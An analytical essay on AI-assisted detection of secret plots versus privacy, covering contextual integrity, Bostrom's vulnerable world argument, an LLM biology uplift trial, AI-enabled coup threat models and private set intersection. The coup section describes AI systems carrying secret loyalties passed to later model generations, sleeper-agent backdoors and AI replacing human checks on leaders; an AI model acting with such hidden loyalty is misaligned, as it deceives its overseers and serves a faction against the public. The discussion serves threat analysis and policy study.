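# Using AI to detect secret plots while protecting privacy, and the power this gives the watchers

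## What is the conflict between watching for secret plots and protecting privacy?

Governments have long read letters, tapped telephones and paid informers to find out who is planning to attack or overthrow them, but the number of people they could employ limited how much they could read. AI loosens that limit because it can go through the messages and records of a whole population. A state or a company could use it to look for a handful of plotters among millions of people who have done nothing wrong. This might make the search less intrusive, because a machine can read a message without any person seeing it, but it might also give whoever runs the software a very good way to find political opponents.

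In a conference talk, Ben Garfinkel (2018) illustrated the basic difficulty with the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag holds a bomb but has no equipment. If she opens the bag, she will find any bomb, but she will also see everything else inside, some of it perhaps quite personal. If she leaves it shut, she respects the owner's privacy but learns nothing. If she has a dog that can smell explosives, she can open the bag only when the dog barks. With a dog that never made mistakes, she would learn only whether the bag holds a bomb. Real dogs do make mistakes, but the more accurate the dog, the less privacy the owner loses. The owner can also see that a dog checked the bag and hear whether it barked, so an officer who simply wants to rummage will find it hard to pretend that it did.

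The bag is awkward because the fact the officer needs comes packed together with facts she doesn't need. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, which Garfinkel co-wrote, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the bundling problem. A doorman who checks a driving licence only needs to know whether the customer is old enough to come in, but he reads the whole card.

### Two failures and two trade-offs

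Garfinkel feared two different futures. In one, states keep collecting more data and getting better at using it, until surveillance slides into authoritarian control. His examples from 2018 were cameras in some Chinese provinces that recognised jaywalkers and fined them automatically, and the idea of a social credit score that would draw on people's posts and offences and affect their jobs and travel. He didn't think either was very significant yet, but he worried about a few more decades of the same.

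In the other future, surveillance is too weak to stop a small group with easy access to means of mass harm. Hurting more than a few hundred people is difficult now, and Garfinkel suspected that this depends to some extent on which technologies exist. If anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials, somebody would almost certainly use one, and catching such people beforehand would probably take very pervasive surveillance. He named synthetic biology, drone swarms and cyber weapons as technologies that people discuss as possible examples, but claimed only that some future technology might make mass harm this easy. The household bomb is a thought experiment about what would follow in that case, and is not by itself a reason to expect it.

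People usually assume that avoiding one of these futures means moving towards the other, and Garfinkel split that assumption into two trade-offs. The bag illustrates the first, between privacy and security. The second is between accountability and security, and his example was the rules police use to choose whom to search. The public has good reason to want to see those rules, to check whether they discriminate, how accurate they are and whether officers follow them. Governments tend to reply that publishing the rules would teach the wrong people how to evade them.

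Solving the privacy trade-off may not solve the other one. A scanner might reveal nothing about innocent people and still rely on a secret list of suspicious traits that no outsider can check.

Garfinkel also gave a political reason for caring about both dangers. Someone who thinks authoritarianism is no danger might happily put a government camera in every home, but other people would block the proposal. The steeper the trade-off, the more likely it is that each side blocks the other's remedy and both dangers remain.

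### Some definitions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Surveillance Ethics* describes surveillance as close and sustained attention to a person or group for a particular reason, which can include listening and even smelling. This description fits a detective following a suspect better than a search of everybody, where there is no suspect until the search finds one. The sociologist David Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines it more broadly as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details", with the aim of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. He allows that it can happen without any operator attending to anyone in particular, as when software builds profiles out of scattered data. On that view, a program that reads a million inboxes and flags nobody has still carried out surveillance. Whether it has invaded anyone's privacy is a separate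 question, and American courts have faced a version of it in cases about sniffer dogs.

A *secret plot* is a concealed plan by a group, inside or outside government, to cause mass harm or seize power unlawfully. This report avoids the word "conspiracy" because it can suggest conspiracy theories. Dissidents who meet in secret to organise a lawful protest don't fit the definition. The definition depends heavily on what counts as unlawful, and a government that writes the laws can also outlaw its opponents.

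The *operator* is whoever runs a monitoring system and can change what it looks for. An analyst who reads the alerts but cannot change the search is not the operator.

Trask and colleagues use the term *structured transparency* for arranging who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they may do with it, so that a wanted use of information doesn't permit unwanted ones. The secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the count without learning how a neighbour voted. The paper breaks the task into technical components, such as hiding the data from the machine's owner. Trask and colleagues say they cover only how to enforce a flow of information once people have agreed on one, and they point to Helen Nissenbaum's work on which flows to want.

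### Privacy as appropriate flow

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the *appropriate* flow of personal information, meaning flow that fits the norms of the social setting it belongs to. Under this theory, which she calls contextual integrity, tenants who tell their landlord about their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings lose no privacy, but a priest who repeats a confession to even one other person violates it. She argues that people who say privacy must give way to security almost always mean that information has to flow for security's sake, so they have already assumed that privacy means stopping flows. If privacy did mean secrecy, every search would reduce it, and the only question would be how much to give up.

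Nissenbaum says that to judge a flow of information, we must specify five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition under which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Consent is a familiar example. A warrant is another, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the information pass only if a judge has been shown probable cause and authorised the search.

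The bag search can be described in these terms. The information is about the traveller, the officer receives it, its type is "explosives or none", and the condition is that a dog has sniffed the bag. If the officer opens the bag without the dog barking, she changes both the type of information and the condition. If she passes the dog's result to the traveller's employer, she changes the recipient. These are separate wrongs, but they are hard to tell apart when thinking only in terms of more or less secrecy.

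This is why the theory suits the search for plots. It contains no presumption in favour of hiding a bomb, so a search that finds only bombs need not count as a loss of privacy. The theory also supports objections to surveillance. Defenders of street cameras argue that anyone in public is visible to passers-by anyway. Nissenbaum answers that people can see the passers-by who see them, but not whoever is watching through a camera. Nissenbaum (2004) had earlier called public surveillance "injustice and even tyranny" in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*.

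On her account, a new practice that breaks an old norm isn't automatically wrong. One weighs the interests of the people affected, then ethical and political values, and then the purposes of the setting. In medicine, her main example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own, so confidentiality serves the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning can favour telling health officials about an infectious disease against the patient's wishes. It seems to apply in much the same way to a search for plots. Reporting a planned attack could serve the purposes of political life, but a system that frightened people out of going to meetings would undermine those purposes.

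Nissenbaum's five items leave out how the recipient uses the information. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as a sixth item, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. This omission matters here because a security agency could receive the same call records under the same kind of warrant and use them either to trace a bomb-maker or to map an opposition party.

Contextual integrity (CI) has also drawn harsher criticism. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) imagines a neutral judge trying to apply the theory. She would have to weigh freedom, democracy, efficiency, security and other values with no ranking among them, and could in good faith reach opposite verdicts on the same facts. He predicts that over many cases the richer and more persistent party wins, and that whatever survives in court long enough becomes a norm, which judges applying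 the theory then protect. His litigants are corporations and consumers, but a security ministry is at least as persistent and can appeal to security. In *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, Prégent (2025) argues that the theory cannot assess technologies that severely disrupt the norms and values of the setting they enter. Software that reads everyone's messages seems to be such a technology, since there is hardly a settled norm about what a machine may read when no person sees it. Nissenbaum's 2019 article partly answers this objection by allowing an evaluator to describe a new flow of information and weigh it directly, without comparing it to an older practice. But the evaluator still has to weigh competing values without a ranking, and Diamantis seems to be right about that problem. The theory is better at describing a search precisely than at deciding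 whether to allow it. The description is still useful because it requires anyone who proposes a search to state who will receive what information, and on what condition.

### Who is watching whom

The word "oversight" covers three relations, and arguments about AI often slip from one to another.

A state can arrest the citizens it watches, so its mistakes and abuses can take away their liberty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the justification for watching tends to differ with the kind of watching. Police who tap one suspect's telephone can point to something about the suspect that makes him liable to it. Cameras that film everyone mostly film people who have done nothing wrong, so their defenders have to appeal to the benefit to the whole community. Searching a whole population for plotters has to be justified in the same way.

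An AI company watches its users. They type their plans and worries into its chatbot, and its machines already have to process the text to reply. The company can close an account or go to the police, but it can't imprison anyone. If it goes to the police, the state learns something it might otherwise have needed a warrant to get.

Society watches governments and AI developers through legislatures, courts, auditors, journalists and sometimes inspectors from other countries. Those being watched are usually the stronger party, and some of their secrets are legitimate. Garfinkel pointed out that arms inspectors who check whether a state is keeping an agreement may also learn the details of its weapons or a private laboratory's intellectual property. Ways of checking that reveal less could make such agreements easier to reach.

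So two people who call for "more oversight of AI" may want opposite things. One may want the company to read its customers' conversations, which adds to the company's power, while the other may want an inspector to read the company's files.

Plotters could be private citizens with a pathogen, customers of an AI company, the company's executives, or ministers and generals. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI to do work that once needed many human accomplices. The people best placed to try this are those who already control the systems. They may even work in the office that operates the detector, where nobody is likely to point it. Garfinkel mentioned a far less serious case of insiders using their access for their own ends. At the US National Security Agency, looking up a partner or an ex was apparently common enough to have a name, "LoveInt", short for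 love intelligence. Appointing someone to supervise such insiders helps only so far, because the supervisor then knows even more and could misuse that knowledge. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

### Garfinkel's optimism and the pessimist's answer

Garfinkel accepts that the trade-offs exist and finds it implausible to deny them, but he thinks technology can reduce them. Surveillance and police work will probably become more automated whatever anyone prefers, and he sees advantages in that. Software can examine data so that officers don't have to, much as a sniffer dog can check a bag without an officer opening it. It can also blur the faces in police camera footage before anyone watches it. Unlike an officer, a program has no personal motive to misuse the data, for example to look up a former partner. Testers can measure a face-recognition system's error rate,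 and the public can then argue about what rate is too high, but nobody knows how often a particular officer's suspicions are right. Contrary to a common belief, investigators can sometimes analyse data without collecting it, because some cryptographic methods let them find a name that appears in several databases without collecting the databases. For the accountability trade-off, he cites work by Joshua Kroll on how an agency can prove to the public that it is following an approved procedure without revealing the procedure's details.

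He called all this a "fairly non-expert view". His point about measuring error rates still holds. His remark that inspectors can often read a program's source code, but not an officer's brain, applies to conventional software. It applies much less to a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that a reader can barely interpret.

A pessimist can point to Nissenbaum, who describes nearly unrestricted flows of data and threats to privacy "orders of magnitude more acute" than before. Machine learning also lets watchers infer sensitive facts from trivial ones, so limits on what they may collect protect privacy less than they appear to. Lyon thinks appeals to privacy can be only a partial response now that surveillance is part of the infrastructure of ordinary life.

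The pessimist has a better argument, though, which is consistent with everything Garfinkel says about the dog. Opening bags is slow and people resent it, so police open few of them. Hardly anyone minds a dog, and it can sniff every bag in the station. A less intrusive method is easier to use on everyone, and once it is in place, the operator can use it to look for something else. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used surveillance to crush open dissent. With perfect software, it could have found dissidents faster without reading any loyal citizen's letters. People don't notice when a program scans their messages, so the Stasi's targets would also have lacked the small protection a traveller gets from seeing the dog and hearing it bark.

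Garfinkel would have to reply with the accountability part of his case, using proofs like Kroll's that the operator is still running the search the public approved. Those proofs would expose an unannounced change in what the search looks for, provided that the people who approve the search are free to refuse it and somebody outside the operator's control checks the proof.

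## How strong is the case for watching everyone?

Having a sniffer dog in every station is worthwhile only if someone might really be carrying a bomb. The best-known argument that whole societies may come to need such screening, and much more, is philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Garfinkel's household bomb is the same kind of thought experiment. Bostrom claims less than readers sometimes suppose, and some steps in his argument have much better support than others, so it helps to consider each step separately.

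### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that the urn holds at least one. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals or at cooperating with each other. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

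The case for watching individuals rests mainly on one kind of black ball, a weapon of mass destruction that is easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Any inventive science student could soon have destroyed a city. He thinks humanity was lucky that physics didn't work that way.

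The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still cause a catastrophe. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But a single group of five would be enough to kill billions if it could spend that year making a germ that only had to be released once.

Somebody also has to be willing to cause the catastrophe. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them, out of hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but the argument only requires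 that some people are both willing and able. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Very few people today seem to be both willing and able, but a black ball would increase their number by making nearly everyone able.

Bostrom then argues for monitoring by ruling out the alternatives. Threats of punishment don't deter people who accept their own destruction. Censorship only delays the danger, because others will rediscover the idea. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are as common as glass. Changing people's motives helps surprisingly little. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to attack might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many attackers a new weapon would require, and one would be enough for some weapons. The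 remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing. As nobody knows in advance who they are, the state has to watch everyone, and if one release could kill billions, every state has to do it.

Finally, the system would take many years to build, and once a black ball appears there might be only hours or days of warning. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could turn last week's journal article into a weapon. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

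Watching citizens would help little against some of the other dangers he considers. If a new technology rewarded whichever state struck first, a government with perfect knowledge of its own citizens would still have reason to strike. He thinks better domestic control might even make this danger worse, since being very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations enabled modern states to fight their bloodiest wars.

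### The freedom tag

To show what intense monitoring might look like, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" everybody wears round the neck. It has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it and may speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. The Orwellian names suggest he doesn't expect readers to find the idea comforting.

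He calculates that if the price fell to about US$140 per person per year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might save money overall, because it would also prevent much ordinary crime. This is one of the more worrying parts of the proposal, because it gives a government reasons to run the system at full strength when no black ball exists.

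Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on all of life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He quotes Sanchez, who imagines compulsory home cameras that the authorities can switch on only with a warrant. They might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when somebody worse took office. Bostrom calls such a standby system "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that building one carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

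Bostrom also limits his conclusion. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. If it is true, that gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Critics sometimes miss this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Bostrom's plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a reader objected in the comments, its author conceded that the wording had been sloppy. Bostrom's reason also covers only acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns, so it doesn't support a government using the tags against tax evaders, let alone protesters.

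### Does AI make biological weapons easy?

Biology is the usual candidate for a black ball, and many people fear that AI models will give a beginner the skills of a trained virologist. Models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but few researchers have checked whether that knowledge helps an untrained person do laboratory work. The largest published attempt is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

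The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a properly equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its published genetic sequence. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

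Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, a difference well within chance. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but that gap fell just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

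Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So after the trial they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the effect of AI on a typical task at about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but it may have made no difference or even lowered success, and it probably didn't triple anyone's chances. Because they chose this analysis after the main one, its result is only suggestive.

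The results also depend on the models used in the trial, all of which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones. Participants began in June 2025 with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and gained GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August, near the end. The trial therefore gives a baseline for mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

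I think the low success rate in both groups matters more for Bostrom's first step than the difference between the groups. Participants had a free laboratory, free materials and unlimited attempts, and about 94 per cent still failed. They also did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, without having to find equipment or combine the steps into a whole project. Even so, the work was far harder than making Bostrom's hypothetical bomb from glass and a battery. But nine beginners did finish. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would also probably try to recruit a trained biologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, and the trial wasn't designed to show how much AI would help such a person.

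The hypothesis could still be true, because it is about what somebody may eventually invent. But anyone who wants universal monitoring today has to base their case on a weapon that hasn't been invented yet, and explain why preparing for it can't wait.

### Plots that need fewer people

The danger discussed so far is that too many people get hold of powerful tools. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about the opposite, that too few people will control AI. They think the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are leaders of the top AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyber attack and political strategy, which they say is far beyond the systems of 2025. They don't claim to know how many leaders would want to seize power.

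Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse. In 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him, the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it. Soldiers have often refused to join coups, and employees have exposed wrongdoing at their companies. A leader who can replace these people with machines no longer has to persuade them or worry that they will tell others what he is doing.

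Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. One is *singular loyalty*, where an AI workforce openly obeys one person. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief. Engineers might then train them to obey both him and the law, without saying which comes first. All of this could be done openly, and in a crisis it might look like ordinary efficiency.

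Another is *secret loyalty*, where an AI appears to serve an institution but really serves somebody else. The head of an AI company might tell the company's AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. That generation could pass it on to later ones, until armies and ministries were using AI systems that had it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until some condition is met, but hiding a flexible and reliable loyalty in a major system would be much harder. Davidson and colleagues think it would currently take so much technical work that somebody would notice, but they worry that AI will eventually do that work.

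The remaining danger is *exclusive access*, where a few people keep the most capable systems for themselves. An executive might restrict a new model to a handful of colleagues for security reasons, possibly genuine ones, and then have millions of copies available to plan a campaign, find weaknesses in a constitution or design weapons. Exclusive access would also increase the other two dangers, because the outsiders who should be checking for a secret loyalty would have weaker AI than the person who hid it.

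In these scenarios, a plot may be hard to catch early. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible ones begin with somebody who wants a moderate amount of power and only later goes further. When that leader makes the important decisions about who controls the AI, there may be no plan yet for a monitor to find.

### How much does a smaller group help?

David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a simple model of how group size affects secrecy. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would involve too many people to stay hidden. If *N* people know a secret, and each has a chance *p* per year of revealing it by accident or on purpose, the chance of exposure within *t* years is

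chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

The term (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that everybody keeps quiet for a year. Subtracting it from one gives the chance that at least one person talks. Grimes treats that as a yearly rate of exposure and uses the exponential to add it up over the years.

He estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The estimates ranged from 4.09 in a million per person per year, for PRISM, to 2.45 in 10,000, for the FBI case. The table applies the formula to a five-year plot.

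| People who know | Chance of exposure, lowest *p* | Chance of exposure, highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |

The formula has been criticized, and Grimes's *Correction* (2016) acknowledged that his original equation holds only when the number of people stays constant. Otherwise, the changing rate has to be integrated over time. The table assumes a constant number, so the correction doesn't affect it. His later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* states the corrected form. A smaller discrepancy remains because a yearly probability isn't quite the same as a rate. Calculated directly, the chance that at least one of 100,000 people talks within five years is 87 per cent at the lowest *p*, rather than 81. For small groups the difference disappears.

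The bigger weakness is the estimate of *p*. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values Grimes used "completely unsupportable", and the criticism has considerable merit. All three secrets in his sample came out. The sample can't include plots that were never exposed, and those are the ones whose members kept quiet best, so the estimate may be too high. Grimes admits this possibility, but he thinks his other choices more than make up for it. He deliberately overcounted the people who knew, for instance by including all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency, which lowers *p*. But nobody knows the size of either error, so we can't tell whether the overcounting makes up for the missing plots.

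His cases also differ from a coup. A public health official who drifts into a bad programme isn't much like an officer chosen by plotters for his loyalty, who faces prison or death if the plot fails. One leak also doesn't always end a secret, though the model assumes it does. The FBI's whistleblower, Frederic Whitehurst, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years, and they ignored him.

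So I wouldn't use the table to estimate the chance of catching any real plot. The comparison between its rows is more reliable. In a small group, the risk of a leak is roughly proportional to the number of people who know, whatever *p* is, so replacing 990 of 1,000 accomplices with obedient machines removes most of that risk. The real effect could be larger, since a leader who needs only ten people can choose the ten he trusts most. The model also leaves out people who refuse to take part but tell no one, and replacing people with machines would remove that obstacle too.

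I think this is a better reason to want new ways of detecting plots than the current evidence on biology. If fewer insiders could reveal a plot, outsiders need other ways to find out about it. But this is a reason to examine AI companies, ministries and armed forces closely, rather than everyone, because hardly any of the eight billion people who would wear Bostrom's tags could stage such a coup.

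### Would narrower measures be enough?

Someone can accept that a biological weapon might become easy to make and still deny that everyone must wear a tag. Governments could stockpile vaccines, improve air filtration, watch for outbreaks and control the supply of dangerous materials. Bostrom himself recommends starting with such measures, including background checks in certain laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. But he argues that each protects against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while. For example, vaccines don't protect against bombs, and controlling materials would not work if a bomb could be made with something as common as glass.

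That is partly right, but universal monitoring has a similar problem, because the software has to know what preparation looks like. Before Szilard's discovery, a camera would have recorded a man putting metal between two sheets of glass, and nobody would have had a reason to stop him. Bostrom acknowledges that success would depend on whether anyone can see the actions and tell them apart from innocent ones. One advantage of a general system is that its operator could add a new suspicious activity to the list within hours, long before a government could round up the world's batteries. The operator could also add opposition meetings to the list in the same way.

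Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of future technologies that would show in advance which ones are dangerous. Even a rough map would give governments more time to prepare narrow defences, which would weaken the argument that only a general system can act in time. I doubt such a map could be complete, but it might be good enough for biology, where specialists already know many of the techniques and materials that worry them.

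For now, controls on materials and laboratories look like a better choice than watching everyone. The beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues worked with supplies and equipment that others had bought for them, and a real plotter would have to obtain these. If the dangerous ingredients became as common as glass, this reasoning would no longer hold, and Bostrom's argument would be much harder to reject.

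### When the monitor is the danger

A more basic objection is that monitoring everyone might do more harm than it prevents. A tyranny that could see everything might never fall, and a permanent one could plausibly do more harm than the loss of 15 per cent of humanity. Bostrom's own definition of an existential catastrophe includes the permanent blighting of humanity's future as well as extinction. To judge the proposal, one therefore has to compare the chance of a black ball that monitoring would stop, multiplied by the harm the ball would do, with the added chance of tyranny, multiplied by the harm of that tyranny. His paper leaves the first chance open and barely discusses how large the second is.

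He replies that people terrified by the destruction of a few cities would build a monitoring system in a hurry, with few safeguards, and might even accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A careful system built in calm times could prevent that and so might make tyranny less likely overall. This is possible, but it assumes that the careful system would keep its safeguards after such an attack. The same terrified public could instead vote to remove them, and a complete monitoring system would already be in place.

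He also suggests dividing control through structured transparency, so that the system runs only when several independent parties agree. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to building a system that works and somewhat resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to succeed.

Such a division would have to hold up in the coup scenarios, where plotters who ran the monitoring could hide their own plot. The president would wear a tag like everyone else, but the officers who watched his feed would work for him. Today some of them might refuse to look away, or might tell a journalist. AI loyal only to him would remove that human check from the monitoring station too. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules, audits and shared access to AI, and don't propose monitoring the population.

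Independent parties would help only if the leader could neither replace them nor act without their approval, and those safeguards are among the first things somebody planning a coup would try to remove. If he succeeded in taking over the system, a search that can find only one kind of thing would be far less useful to him than cameras worn around everyone's necks.

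## How can a search find a match without exposing everyone else?

Computer scientists can build some searches that find only one kind of thing. The case of the High Country Bandits, who robbed banks in the United States, is a useful example. The FBI wanted to know whether any one phone had been near three of the banks at the times of the robberies. An investigator who knows only a place and a time can ask a judge to approve a "tower dump", according to the Benton Institute's *How "cell tower dumps" caught the High Country Bandits*. Phone companies then hand over the records of every phone that registered with a particular mast at that time. The FBI's dumps covered about 150,000 users in total. Only one phone had been near all three banks, and the FBI arrested its owner and proved that he was one of the robbers.

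The search worked, but the FBI also took the numbers of about 149,999 people besides the robber who had simply been near a bank. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, write that they don't know whether the FBI kept those numbers, investigated any of their owners or gave the lists to other agencies. No established procedure required the FBI to account for the numbers.

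### What can go wrong, and what would prevent it

Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles to controlling what people do with information, and the FBI's search illustrates all of them. The *copy problem* is that the technology doesn't stop people who receive information from using it however they like. Once the lists were on the FBI's computers, only rules and good behaviour could keep agents from using them again in an unrelated case. The *bundling problem* arose, as it does with the driving licence, because the FBI needed one number but had to take three whole lists to find it. Sending an inspector to check that agents deleted the rest would have raised the *recursive oversight problem*, because the inspector could have copied the lists too.

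They also name five properties that a controlled flow of information may need, though not always all five. *Input privacy* means that whoever does the computing cannot read the data. In the bank case, the FBI's computers would compare the lists without letting any agent see the phone numbers on them.

*Output privacy* means that nobody can work back from the result to the data that went in. An agent who gets only the robber's number learns nothing about who else was near the banks. But suppose the agent replaces two of the three lists with lists that contain only his ex-wife's number. The search will then find a match only if she was near the remaining bank, so he learns whether she was there even though every list stayed encrypted.

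*Input verification* would stop that trick by requiring proof that each list came from a phone company and covered the right mast at the right hour. That proof can be a digital signature or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Output verification* checks that the computers ran the agreed comparison and reported its true result. An auditor can check an ordinary search by repeating it, but then he sees the lists. Trask and colleagues think cryptographic tools can let him check the result without seeing them.

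*Flow governance* concerns who can change the search. If the FBI alone can add a fourth list, or reduce the requirement from three banks to two, the other properties protect the public only until the FBI decides to make such a change.

Trask and colleagues concede that nothing will truly solve the copy problem. Still, an agency that never holds a readable list has much less to copy.

### Comparing scrambled lists

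*Private set intersection* is a cryptographic method that finds the entries common to several lists without revealing the other entries. One version uses encryption that gives the same result whichever key is applied first.

Suppose two companies each have a list of two phones, identified by small numbers. The first company has phones 2 and 10 and a secret key, 3. The second has phones 2 and 7 and a secret key, 5. To encrypt an identifier, a company raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder, which is called working modulo 23. The first company computes 2³ and sends the result, 8, to the second company, which raises it to the fifth power, gets 32,768 and keeps the remainder, 16. In the other direction, the second company computes 2⁵, which is 32, and sends the remainder, 9, to the first company. The first company cubes 9, gets 729 and also ends up with a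 remainder of 16.

| Whose list | Identifier | After the owner's key | After the other company's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| First company | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Second company | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| Second company | 7 | 17 | 14 |

The companies compare the last column. The number 16 appears on both lists, so they have one phone in common. The first company has seen the second company's other phone only as 17 and then 14, and can't turn either number back into 7 without the second company's key. If both companies agree, they can reverse the process for the match alone. Raising 16 to the ninth power undoes the key 5 and gives 8, and raising 8 to the fifteenth power undoes the key 3 and gives 2.

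An eavesdropper could break this by hand, because modulo 23 there are only 22 possible identifiers and ten usable keys to try. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the key. In one set of tests, Segal and colleagues used 2,048-bit keys, which are about 617 digits long. The keys also have to be secret. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so if the scrambling needed no secret key, anyone could scramble all of them and look up which number produced each result.

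### The bank search step by step

Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, adapted private set intersection to tower dumps. Their version is more complicated than the toy example because the agencies that compare the lists must not be able to read any of them, including the ones they supply. It works like this:

1. A repository holds the lists. Every phone number on them has a layer of encryption from each agency, so no agency can read it alone. This encryption, called ElGamal, is random: the same phone looks different each time it appears. A thief who took the lists couldn't even tell whether they had a phone in common.
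2. The agencies agree which lists to compare. Each then makes a temporary key for another cipher, Pohlig-Hellman, which works like the toy example and always turns the same phone number into the same result.
3. The lists go round the agencies. Each agency removes its own random layer and adds a layer with its temporary key. It can do this because the layers come off in any order, and the other agencies' layers keep the numbers hidden from it.
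4. When every agency has had its turn, the same phone looks the same on every list. The agencies pick out the entries that appear on all three and count them.
5. If there are far more matches than they expected, any single agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read the entries. Otherwise the agencies use their keys together to decrypt the matches, and nothing else.

In the bank case, the agencies would have decrypted one phone number instead of collecting 150,000, exposing no bystanders instead of 149,999. The search would still have identified anyone innocent who happened to be near all three banks, but any competent investigator would want to talk to that person anyway. The agencies would also have learned a little about the lists as a whole, such as how many scrambled numbers appeared on two of the three.

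The search is fast enough for an investigation that lasts days. The original program took 116.2 minutes to compare 150,000 entries on three computers. Segal and colleagues later cut this to 10.5 minutes, mainly by processing many entries at once on better machines.

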